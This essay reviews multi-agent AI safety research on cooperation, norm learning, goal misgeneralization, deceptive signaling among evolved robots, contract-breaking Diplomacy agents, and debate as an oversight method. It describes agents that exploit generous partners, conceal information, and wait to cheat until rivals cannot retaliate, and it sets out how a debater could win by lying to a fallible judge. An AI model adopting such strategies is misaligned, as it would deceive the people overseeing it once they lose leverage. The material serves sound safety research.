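When playing among themselves, the agents trained on group earnings did nearly three times as well as the selfish ones, but they lost this advantage once strangers outnumbered them or defectors arrived. Leibo and colleagues found the same pattern in several other games and attributed it to overfitting. These agents had learned only how to cooperate in training, so defectors could exploit them. This supports Baker's warning about agents that have never met defection.

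The agents trained on group earnings made little even among strangers that nearly always cooperated, so defectors can't be the cause. One possible reason is that an agent rewarded for everyone's earnings can let the others do the work, a known problem with group rewards. But selfish agents didn't do better everywhere. In Melting Pot's version of Cleanup, only the agents trained on group earnings learned to clean the river. The best of them earned 188.6 each with familiar partners, but 28.4 when three of the seven players were strangers that never cleaned. Leibo and colleagues concluded that agents would need to balance selfishness and generosity according to the situation, which is what RUSP tries to teach. They did not test agents trained with RUSP.

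A high score in Melting Pot doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is safe, because the score measures only what the tested agents earn. The selfish agent earned its 30.9 among generous strangers by exploiting them. Ngo's test would therefore need a different measure. Leibo and colleagues suggested using the strangers' earnings as a rough indication of how the agents might affect people. By that measure, the agents trained on group earnings usually did better, except in a few games that they had never learned to play properly.

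Ngo's test involves new environments as well as new partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They began with a small game in which two agents had to move to different green squares. Agents that practiced in one fixed layout developed habits, such as one always going up and the other down, and failed when paired with a partner from another training run with different habits. Woodward's assistants had shown a similar problem. Agents that practiced with many different partners did better in the fixed layout but failed when the squares moved.

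Jha and colleagues instead trained each agent with a single partner, a copy of itself, and changed the layout in every episode. A habit like "always go up" is useless if the squares keep moving, so the agents had to learn something more general about sharing the work. In the original layout, which these agents had never seen, they scored 0.931 with new partners, close to an ideal player's 0.955.

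The same approach worked in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. A program generated kitchens from about 10<sup>17</sup> possible layouts, and the agents trained for 3 billion steps. In five standard kitchens held out of training, they cooperated with new partners better on average than agents that had trained in those kitchens. In 100 other new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen with the two leading methods scored 0. With the same amount of training, adding varied partners to the varied kitchens lowered the score in the standard kitchens from 130.5 to 28.2, apparently because the partners' random moves made learning harder.

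Eighty people then played with the agents in the two hardest standard kitchens, 40 in each. The agents trained across many kitchens scored higher than agents that practiced with a population of partners in the test kitchen, but lower than the best specialist method. People still rated them more adaptable and less frustrating than the specialists. The agents trained across many kitchens also bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues think getting out of a partner's way may be a general norm that these agents learned because it is useful in nearly every kitchen.

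This is good evidence that cooperative skills can extend to strangers, including people, without any human data in training. But the kitchens don't test whether agents will resist a temptation to defect. Both cooks receive the same reward for every soup, so neither can gain by taking what the other has made.

More recently, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) returns to agents with conflicting interests. Weis and colleagues trained sequence models, which choose actions based on the history of an episode, against a diverse range of other players. The models learned to work out during an episode whom they were playing and to adopt the best response. Weis and colleagues see this combination of ordinary RL and varied partners as a scalable way to learn cooperation. It fits Baker's finding that old opponents made reciprocity more stable.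 But the best response to a partner that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect, so an agent that becomes very good at reading strangers could also become very good at recognizing which ones it can safely exploit.

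## Learning from other agents' punishments and examples

Baker's agents learned to withhold cooperation from partners that had defected. Human groups also punish rule-breaking that harms nobody. In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo wrote that work on learning group norms by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and others was probably the most central example of a safety technique that relies on multi-agent environments. An agent can learn norms from the punishments it sees and receives. It can also copy others who seem to know what they are doing, but it then needs a way to choose whom to copy.

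### Why harmless rules might be useful

Most of the rules people live by are unwritten and differ between groups, so an AI system that works among people will have to learn many of them by observation. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) divides a group's rules into two kinds. Following an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits someone else, while following a "silly rule", such as a dress code, does not. Group members may still care deeply about a silly rule and punish anyone who breaks it.

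The main example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers, keep the arrows warm and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system learning to make arrows might work out that a cold arrow flies just as well and skip the smoking. But the one man who makes his arrows differently, with bright feathers and extra length, is mocked and doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

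Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that silly rules help people decide whether to stay in a group, because they need to know whether others will enforce the rules that protect them. Serious violations may be rare, so a member who watched only those would learn slowly. Silly rules provide many more chances to see whether people enforce rules, and little is at stake if they don't.

In their model, each member of a group either always punishes violations or never does. In every interaction, one member is the potential victim and another is a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses anything. Members don't know how many punishers there are, but they update their estimate after each interaction. They can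 also leave the group for a payoff of 0. Interactions over silly rules are added to those over important rules rather than replacing them.

Suppose 80% of members are punishers, and a newcomer starts as if it had already met one punisher and one non-punisher. After one important interaction, there is a 20% chance that the newcomer has met a non-punisher and estimates that only a third of members are punishers. If nine silly interactions happen in the same period, the newcomer has ten observations, and the chance that it estimates the share at half or less falls to about 3%.

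If punishers lose nothing by enforcing rules, more silly rules are always better. But in simulations where punishers gave up 0.02 per interaction to show that they would enforce the rules, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. When 95% of interactions involve silly rules, only one in 20 is important, so punishers lose 0.4 for each chance to gain 1. When the loss per interaction was much smaller, groups with many silly rules were more likely to survive a false alarm that there were too few punishers. They also broke up sooner when there really were too few, which was better for their members than staying.

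### Practice at enforcing rules

A silly rule might also help by giving agents practice. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, tested this with RL agents. (A first version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), came out a year before Ngo's *Eight claims*.)

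The agents trained in populations of 12, with eight at a time foraging in a small two-dimensional world for 1,000 steps. Berries were plentiful and worth 4 points each, but one color was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, it began getting only 1 point for each berry. By then it had usually eaten many others, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the drop.

Agents could also zap each other with a beam, which normally took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In some populations the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one changed color in a way only the others could see. Zapping a marked agent earned the punisher a net 15 points and removed the mark. The taboo therefore turned a delayed loss into a quick one, because an agent that ate the berry gained 4 points and then lost 35 if another agent noticed and zapped it. In other populations,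 a harmless berry was also taboo, with the same mark and penalties.

Without any taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo on the poisonous berry they did, and the group's total reward was higher even after subtracting what was lost to punishments. In the middle of training, groups with the extra, silly taboo earned the most. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that these groups earned significantly more than groups with the single taboo in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the difference in the sixth was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

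The agents consistently learned first to stop zapping unmarked agents, then to get better at zapping marked ones, and finally to avoid taboo berries. The silly taboo sped this up by giving them more offenders to practice on. Chasing and zapping an offender works the same way whatever the offender ate, so practice enforcing one taboo carries over to another. Agents have to learn to avoid each color of berry separately, and they learn this faster when punishment is quick and reliable. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, even though twice as many of the berries around them were taboo.

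Köster and colleagues also tested agents alone, each in an otherwise empty room with a single object for up to 30 steps. Agents from populations with taboos tended to avoid the poisonous berry, and those trained with the silly rule also avoided the harmless taboo berry, even though no other agent was there to punish them.

Self-interest is a simpler explanation for this behavior than agents following the norm for its own sake. In training, a mark stayed on an agent until someone zapped it, so a taboo berry eaten in private could still lead to punishment later. An agent that cared only about its own points would have learned to avoid taboo berries whether or not it was alone. A better test would be to let agents learn that a private violation leaves no mark, and then check whether they still comply.

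Social pressure led agents to comply with the taboo, but the experimenters chose which berries were taboo and gave agents a large reward for punishing offenders. Köster and colleagues say they did not show how punishment could arise without such a reward.

### Agents that work out what to punish

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed part of this support by not telling their agents which behavior was wrong. Every agent could see every punishment and every occasion when an agent could have punished another and didn't. Each agent used these records to train a classifier, a small neural network that used the punisher's view of a scene to predict whether the group would disapprove.

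The agent then received a bonus for punishing in line with the group. If *p* is the classifier's estimate that the group would disapprove, zapping another agent added

+*α* when *p* ≥ 0.5, and −*β* when *p* < 0.5,

to the agent's reward, with *β* usually twice *α*. Not zapping added nothing. Agents therefore had a built-in motive to enforce whatever norm the group already had, but the content of that norm came from the agents themselves.

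Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in two games. In the first, agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each color grew faster the more of the field it covered. Half the agents got double the reward for red berries, and the other half got double for green. The group needed to agree on a color, and every agent preferred eating to planting. An agent took on the color it had last planted and could turn gray after eating, so others could spot agents that weren't helping.

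In 20 runs, agents with the classifier converged on a single color more than agents without it and earned more in total. The other game was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grew only if the agents concentrated on cleaning one kind. Over ten runs, the classifier raised the group's earnings there too. Agents with the classifier punished each other in a more useful pattern rather than less often. Their total number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game.

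A shared database of punishments could easily include punishments by people. Vinitsky and colleagues suggested that human drivers could honk at self-driving cars or leave them one-star reviews, just as the cars sanction one another. A city's cars could then adapt to local customs without anyone writing them down. Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as agents with access to all the punishments.

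### How a group gets stuck with a bad norm

No agent in the berry game preferred blue, yet some groups ended up growing mostly blue berries. If agents happened to plant blue early and zapped those that didn't help, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved. The bonus then encouraged every agent to enforce blue planting.

A simplified calculation shows why such a norm can last. Suppose the yield of a patch is proportional to the share of the field in its color, and agents eat whatever grows. When the colors are evenly mixed, an agent that likes red averages about 0.44 per patch. In an all-blue field it gets 1, so even the blue norm is much better than having none. In an all-red field it would get 2, and an agent that likes green would still get 1, so a switch from blue to red would help half the group and hurt nobody. But halfway through the switch, the agent that likes red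 gets 0.75 and the one that likes green gets 0.5, so both are temporarily worse off than under the blue norm. The first agents to plant red also get zapped.

The design of the agents made early accidents harder to correct. Vinitsky and colleagues froze each agent's classifier after 50 million steps, early in training. When they let the classifiers keep learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. This may be because agents had stopped doing whatever the group punished, so the classifiers got no more examples of it and stopped labelling it as wrong. Freezing the classifiers solved this, but it also locked in the agents' idea of wrongdoing before they had much experience of the consequences.

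Vinitsky and colleagues warned that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. Köster's agents would have the same problem, because they earned as much for enforcing the silly taboo as for the useful one. If the experimenters had made the most nutritious berry taboo, the agents would presumably have learned to enforce that too.

An agent that has learned to uphold its group's norms will only be as good as those norms, which limits what norm learning can do for safety. A training environment with thousands of agents and a few people may develop norms that suit the agents. If agents rarely punish each other for misleading a person, the classifier may learn to label this behavior acceptable. A designer could give more weight to human sanctions, but that means deciding in advance whose disapproval matters more.

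### Rules and habits

Language models don't yet seem to learn norms reliably in this way. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a newcomer join two other language-model agents in discussing difficult exam questions. The established agents followed a silly rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble" or writing more than 400 words. If the newcomer broke the rule, they withheld their reasoning and replied only "No response." The newcomer answered more questions correctly when the others shared their reasoning, so it had good reason to work out the rule.

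In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer with access to the group's last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the group's norm, even when the newcomer was a frontier model. It did better with an added component that looked for the norm and edited its messages to fit, but success varied greatly with the kind of norm and the model. Unlike Köster's agents, which had hundreds of millions of training steps, these models had to work out the norm from a handful of conversations without further training.

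Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents some habits unrelated to the rule, and the newcomer tended to copy these too. In one case, the rule was to include a particular symbol, but the component concluded that every message also needed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Models that followed the real rule better usually copied more of the irrelevant habits as well. Comparing messages that received replies with those that went unanswered reduced the copying somewhat, but it continued even when Wynn and colleagues explicitly penalized it.

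Children also copy unnecessary actions. Wynn and colleagues point out that they do so because they take the actions to be norms, and that they do it less when the actions are costly or have another explanation. The Awá example is about the opposite mistake, in which a system drops a practice that looks useless but is actually a rule. To avoid both mistakes, an agent has to notice what the group punishes as well as what its members do.

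### Following an expert

Copying is often a good strategy. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a team at DeepMind aimed to train agents to do it well. Cultural transmission is the passing of knowledge from one individual to another, and Ngo had suggested that making agents depend on it might encourage obedience.

An agent moved around a three-dimensional world with hills, obstacles and several colored spheres. It had to visit the spheres in a particular cyclic order, chosen at random for each episode. It earned 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and lost 1 for entering a wrong one. The first sphere always earned a point, and the reverse order was equally good. With *n* spheres, the chance of guessing a correct cycle is

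2 / (*n* − 1)!,

which is one in three for four spheres, but only one in 12 for five and one in 60 for six.

The world usually also contained an expert, a scripted bot that knew the order. The agent got no reward for following the expert, but following it led to the right spheres, while exploring alone led to frequent penalties. The expert also disappeared at random during training, so the agent had to memorize the route to keep scoring when the expert was gone.

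During training, the network also had to predict where the other avatar was, which made it keep track of the expert. Without this extra objective, agents failed to solve even part of the task. They also failed without an expert or without memory.

To measure how much an agent had learned from the expert, the team compared its score when the expert was present throughout (*A*_full), present for the first half (*A*_half) and absent (*A*_solo). If the expert scores *E*, the measure is

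½ (*A*_full − *A*_solo) / *E* + ½ (*A*_half − *A*_solo) / *E*.

An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0. One that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing matches the expert while the expert is present and earns nothing after the expert leaves, for a total of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. One that also remembers the route perfectly scores 1.

In a small, flat world with four spheres, the measure rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the expert, then approached 1 as it learned to remember. The measure then fell back toward 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order of the spheres by trial and error and no longer needed the expert. The team saw this only in agents that had already learned from an expert.

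The team wanted an agent that kept learning from others, so it added an automatic curriculum. Whenever the agent was learning well from the expert, the program made the worlds larger, rougher or more crowded. When only the size of the world changed, the agent no longer reached the independent stage. The best agent trained with many such changes at once. It scored 0.85 on the same measure in new worlds with four spheres and no obstacles, where recordings of a person's movements replaced the scripted expert. It could also follow the route long after the expert had left.

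### The misleading partner

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) then paired this agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that visited the spheres in a very bad order. The agent followed the bot from one wrong sphere to the next, losing points, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Its observations included its past reward, so it had the information to tell that something was wrong.

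Ideally, the agent would have followed the anti-expert at first, noticed the penalty, and then looked for the correct order alone. But in training, a visible partner had always been right, so an agent that aimed to follow its partner and remember the route would have earned the same reward as one that aimed to visit the spheres in the correct order. Training produced the follower even though the reward was correct throughout.

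Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization, which by their definition requires the agent to keep the abilities it would need for the intended goal. For contrast, they turned the agent's view of the world upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a fairly harmless failure of ability. The agent with the anti-expert scored so low because it crossed difficult terrain skillfully.

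It is less certain that the agent had the abilities it needed. The curriculum was designed to keep experts useful, so it may have prevented the agent from learning to find the order by itself. Even so, an agent that wanted points could have stopped moving, which would usually have earned 0 or 1, more than it got by following the anti-expert.

This case is more persuasive than most demonstrations of goal misgeneralization because it was unintended. The DeepMind team built the agent to learn from others, and the failure was found afterward. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their other examples were designed to fail, so those examples provide little evidence about how common the problem is.

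The result is partly encouraging for shaping motives through social pressure. The agent kept following even though it lost points by doing so and had every opportunity to notice. Ngo wanted obedience that would persist in this kind of situation. Here it emerged without any direct reward, because following had been useful. However, the agent followed whichever partner was present, and its network was no longer learning. If training had continued with anti-experts, RL would have started to weaken the habit.

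### Would unreliable partners have helped?

According to Shah and colleagues, the DeepMind team suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent would learn whom to copy. There is good reason to expect this to work, because an agent that follows its partner until it receives a penalty does just as well with an expert as one that always follows, and much better with an anti-expert. Even a modest share of bad partners should therefore favor selective agents, though the share would have to be large enough to noticeably affect the average score, as with the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

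More varied training also fixed simpler cases of misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, which it could destroy by picking up shields. When episodes lasted only 25 steps, monsters were nearly always around, and the agent learned to value shields too highly. In longer tests it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, didn't have this problem. Greater variety also prevented misgeneralization in CoinRun, a platform game in which agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of looking for the coin.

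Baker's agents likewise learned to reciprocate by training with varied partners. But a designer has to think of the right kinds of bad partner. An agent trained on experts and anti-experts might learn to judge its partner by the first few spheres, so a partner that was right ten times and then went wrong could still mislead it. Shah and colleagues considered choosing what to vary the main difficulty with the approach, because many features of training stay fixed without anyone noticing. They also discussed another remedy, in which the agent keeps track of several goals that fit the training data and asks a person when they conflict. "Follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in order" would conflict at the first penalty. But an agent that asked about every conflict might ask too often to be useful.

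The spheres also make it unusually easy to be selective, because a wrong sphere brings an immediate penalty. In real work, bad advice may cause harm only much later, as the poisonous berry does, so an agent that becomes suspicious only after a penalty would do so too late. Punishment from other agents can make the penalty come sooner, but only if the group has the right norm.

Selectivity could also undermine obedience. An agent that learns to abandon any partner whose lead lowers its score has learned to disobey unwelcome instructions, which is the opposite of what Ngo wanted. To get an agent that ignores anti-experts but still obeys people, a designer would have to make its trust depend on who the partner is, and include cases in training where following the right person doesn't raise its score.

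## Conditions under which agents learn honest communication

Agents that compete often gain from misleading each other. One commenter on *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* noted that honesty, like deception, arose among competing humans, and leaned towards optimism about whether AI systems would deceive people. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that honesty evolved because groups did better when their members could make honest commitments or when lying was bad for the liar. In this view, a single system that learns from a fixed set of human judges isn't part of such a group, so deception would almost certainly benefit it more than honesty. Agents that train together might form such a group, but the conditions for cooperation seemed fragile to the commenter, who saw less reason to expect honesty towards humans.

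The first commenter replied that multi-agent training might supply the missing pressure. The second commenter then quoted the biologist J. B. S. Haldane on how such pressure works in nature. Suppose a rare gene makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, and the carrier has a one in ten chance of drowning. If the child is the carrier's own, it has an even chance of carrying the gene too, so such rescues save five copies of the gene for each one lost. For a nephew the ratio is two and a half to one, and for an unrelated child the gene almost always loses.

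A truthful signal can be like the rescue, because it often helps the listener but leaves the sender worse off. If the second commenter is right, honest signals should spread where senders benefit when their listeners do well, whether through assortment or for some other reason, and disappear where senders don't benefit.

### Robots that signal near food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, a group of roboticists and biologists in Lausanne, had already run almost exactly this experiment. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), they simulated groups of ten small robots in an arena three meters square. Food at one end and poison at the other both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving right up to them. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost one for the same time at the poison. It could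 also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not lower its score, but only eight robots fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others might be pushed away.

The robots did not learn during their lives. Each had a fixed neural network with 30 connections, whose strengths came from an artificial genome. The program bred each new generation from 20% of the robots in the previous one, with some mutation, for 500 generations. The first genomes were random, so the robots started with no strategy for moving or for responding to blue light.

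Floreano and colleagues tested colonies of ten cloned robots and colonies of ten unrelated robots. For each type, they bred the next generation either from the best individuals or from every member of the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with colonies whose blue lights were disabled.

| Members of a colony | Best individuals reproduce | Best colonies reproduce |
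|---|---|---|
| Clones | Reliable signals | Reliable signals |
| Unrelated robots | Misleading signals | Reliable signals |

When colonies consisted of clones and were selected as groups, robots learned to light up near the food in 12 of the 20 runs, and blue light attracted the others in all 12. In the remaining eight runs, they lit up near the poison, and the others avoided blue light in seven of these. Both codes are honest, but signaling food worked better, with an average score of 259.6 compared with 197.0 for signaling poison. Yet no population switched codes in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have ruined the communication.

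Clones also signaled reliably when the program selected individuals. Each clone shared its colony with nine copies of itself, so a genome that produced misleading signals would harm the robots that carried it. Unrelated robots selected by colony had a different reason to be honest, since each could reproduce only if the whole colony did well. The pressure to be honest seems to have been weaker in these two cases. Where robots used the poison code, they lit up only 18.3% and 24.0% of the time when they detected poison, compared with 82.3% for clones selected by colony.

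Unrelated robots selected as individuals had no stake in one another's success. In all 20 runs they tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of those runs other robots were still attracted to the light. These colonies did significantly worse than colonies that could not communicate with lights.

Floreano and colleagues suggested that robots kept following misleading lights because the attraction to light evolved before the deception. Early robots lit up at random, and because they gathered at the food, most of the light was there. Following blue light therefore helped robots find food. Shining a light elsewhere became useful only after robots had evolved this attraction. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

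### Why the robots never went completely dark

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied this last combination more closely and described it as concealment rather than deception. They first forced the robots to light up at random half the time. Within a few generations, the robots crowded around the food, so more light came from there than from elsewhere. This revealed the food's location even though the robots weren't signaling, and after generation 9 blue light attracted them.

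When Mitri and colleagues let robots evolve how they used their lights, the information the lights provided peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply until generation 46, as the robots lit up less near the food. But they never stopped entirely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time.

As the robots evolve to conceal the food, the selection pressure to conceal it weakens. Once the light carries little information, the other robots mostly stop following it, so a robot that lights up at the food loses very little, and mutations that switch the light back on can survive. Cutting the mutation rate by a factor of 100 reduced signaling near the food by a third, but the light remained just as informative, because the robots had also become better at finding the food and more of them gathered there.

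The earlier experiment compared only clones and strangers. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, mixed the two in groups of eight to get five levels of relatedness, always selecting individuals. To measure reliability, they divided a robot's view into quarters and ranked them by how much blue light each contained. If *w*₁ is the share of the time that the food lay in the brightest quarter, *w*₂ the share in the next brightest, and so on, the reliability of the signal is

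*R* = 1 − *H* / ln 4, where *H* = −(*w*₁ ln *w*₁ + … + *w*₄ ln *w*₄).

When the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, *R* is 0. When it is in the brightest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, *R* is about 0.32. Across the experiments, reliability rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and groups with more reliable signals found more food. How often the robots lit up did not correlate significantly with relatedness, so counting signals would have been a poor way to find the honest groups.

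This measure also gives a score of 1 if the food is always in the *darkest* quarter. Listeners that keep adapting can learn to drive away from the light, so a signal that always misleads is as informative as an accurate one. Misleading signals can last only if they are mixed with enough accurate ones for listeners to keep following the light, or if the listeners have stopped learning.

The robots' results support the second commenter on the main point, since honesty needed a shared stake, which the experimenters had to supply. But relatedness has no obvious equivalent in RL. Evolution favors a genome based on how well all its carriers do, whereas ordinary RL reinforces an agent's action based on the reward that agent later receives. Baker's selfish agents learned to defect even against copies of themselves. Colony selection has a closer equivalent in RL, a reward shared by the whole group,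 but that reward has a similar drawback. With the lights disabled, unrelated robots selected by colony were the worst foragers, probably because colony selection keeps poor foragers that have good companions.

Even the reliable robots did not prefer truth to falsehood, because a network with 30 connections is too small to represent another robot's beliefs. They also didn't calculate whether honesty would benefit them. The network's input doesn't distinguish clones from strangers, so a robot that evolved among clones would presumably keep marking the food for strangers throughout its lifetime, even if they pushed it aside. Only further selection among strangers would change this behavior in later generations.

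### Keeping promises in Diplomacy

The robots also couldn't punish a companion that misled them, but players of the board game Diplomacy can. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, negotiating before each turn and then revealing their moves at the same time. Players often need each other's support to advance their armies, so agreements are valuable, but the rules don't force anyone to keep them.

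In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that had learned to play without talking, first by imitating human games and then through RL. They froze the agents' networks and added a procedure for agreeing on contracts about the next turn. In one version, two agents could only agree not to attack each other. In the other, a contract specified every move that both would make. The agents chose contracts by simulating what might happen under each one and looking for one that benefited both sides.

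When contracts were binding, agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not negotiate, and agents that could only agree on peace won up to 56% more often. Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that broke contracts. The more sophisticated kind assumed that its partner would keep the contract and looked for the move that took most advantage of this. It won two or three times as often as the agents that kept their contracts.

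One defense was to stop negotiating for the rest of the game with any agent that broke a contract. This reduced the advantage of cheating, and sometimes reversed it. Another was to retaliate. After a partner broke a contract, a sanctioning agent chose its moves to maximize

*V*(own) − *α* × *V*(cheat),

where the two values are estimates of each player's chance of winning, and *α* was 1. Suppose one move would give the sanctioning agent a 20% chance and the cheat a 25% chance, while another would give them 17% and 10%. The first move scores −0.05 and the second 0.07, so the agent gives up 3 percentage points to cost the cheat 15. When most of the players were sanctioning agents, those that broke contracts whenever it looked profitable won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

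Kramár and colleagues then tried to beat the defense with an agent that kept every contract until the immediate gain from cheating was above one threshold and the other players' remaining ability to retaliate was below another. They tuned both thresholds over many games against six sanctioning agents.

The best version kept 99.8% of its contracts when agents could agree only on peace, and 99.7% when they agreed on exact moves. Its advantage over the sanctioning agents had almost disappeared, since it won only 1.7% more often with peace contracts and 1.0% more often with exact ones. In games where it did cheat, it waited on average until turn 82 of 101 with peace contracts and turn 93 of 110 with exact ones. It then won about 53% of those games, whereas seven equal players would each win about 14%. (Part of this difference is due to the agent's choosing moments when its rivals were already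 weak.)

This honesty lasts only while agents gain nothing by lying. The tuned agent's rule and behavior both make that clear, but judged only by the share of promises it kept, it would have seemed almost perfectly trustworthy. Baker's agents couldn't tell when a game would end, so the threat of retaliation never went away. Here the threat faded as the game went on, and the cheating began. An AI system that was honest with people for the same reason would start deceiving them once they could no longer retaliate, like the agent that waits until it controls the granary.

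Kramár and colleagues programmed the sanctioning agents to keep contracts and to punish those who broke them, so the agents' honesty doesn't tell us much about learning. Punishing others can leave an agent worse off, and if the agents could keep learning, some might stop punishing or start breaking contracts. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to an equilibrium. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) suggested in a shorter account, *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, that repeated games against the same opponents, or a system of trust and reputation, might help stop cooperation from eroding.

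Diplomacy also makes dishonesty easy to catch, because a contract covers only the next turn and everyone sees the moves. By contrast, other agents may never discover a false claim about something hidden, in which case they won't know to punish it.

### Paying a rival to expose falsehoods

One way to expose hidden falsehoods is to reward another agent for finding them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training an AI system to debate a copy of itself in front of a human judge. Both copies see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and each is trained to win.

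The debaters have no common interest, a condition that led the robots to deceive. But debaters earn their reward from the judge, so if one of them lies, the other can win by explaining why the claim is false. Irving and colleagues hoped that this would make honesty the best strategy. Their central claim was that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they said that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

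One of their examples is counting prime numbers, which may take the judge far too long. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26. Bob asks how many there are up to 50 and how many from 51 to 100, and her two answers have to add up to 26. If she correctly says 15 for the first half, she has to say 11 for the second, where there are really 10. Bob points to the second half, Alice has to divide it again, and after at most seven rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. If that number is 91, the judge only has to check that 7 × 13 = 91. With a billion numbers, about 30 rounds are enough. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

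The argument works similarly for everyday questions. Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation, and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear everything about both places, because each debater picks the reply that most weakens the other's case.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe how far this could extend a judge's reach. Let *H* be a judge that can check a short argument quickly. A judge who hears one side can confirm an answer to question *q* if there is some argument *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) is true. This covers the class of problems called NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. In a debate, Alice needs an argument *x*₀ such that for every reply *x*₁ from Bob she has a further argument *x*₂,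 and so on:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …).

If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This class is thought to be much larger than the one they can settle in a fixed number of rounds.

This assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes a mistake in its own checks. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption about computing power. In its protocol, a debater with limited computing power who argues for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, whatever the other side does. But the protocol still needs a judge that follows the rules exactly.

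Training also has to reach the honest strategy and stay there. Irving and colleagues noted that debaters might become honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose to an opponent that started lying again. The same kind of forgetting can make self-play cycle between strategies in other games.

### When the judge can be fooled

The main objection to debate is that the judge could be deceived. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether people could accurately judge debaters who are much better than them at persuasion and deception, and whether telling the truth is still easier than lying when statements are hard to check.

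A debater can learn to lie even when the judge is right most of the time. Suppose that on 90% of questions the judge sides with the true answer 80% of the time. On the other 10%, the truth sounds implausible, and the judge sides with it only 30% of the time. A debater that always defends the true answer against a false one wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% of its debates. One that defends the false answer whenever the truth sounds implausible wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 79%. If debaters can recognize when the truth sounds implausible, RL will favor the second strategy, which defends whichever answer is more likely to win. That answer is the true one on 90% of questions.

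Irving and colleagues' experiment avoided most of this problem. Two agents debated which handwritten digit an image showed, in front of a classifier that could see only the pixels they revealed. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues wrote that debate works only if evidence revealed this way can't be a lie.

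Language models can invent evidence as well as select it, and early debate experiments with them had mixed results. According to a review of this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), short debates did not make judges more accurate on a set of reading-comprehension questions when the judges lacked full access to the information. But judges did better with debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could consult a source text that the judges couldn't see. These experiments tested debate as a way to inform a judge and did not train models to be more honest.

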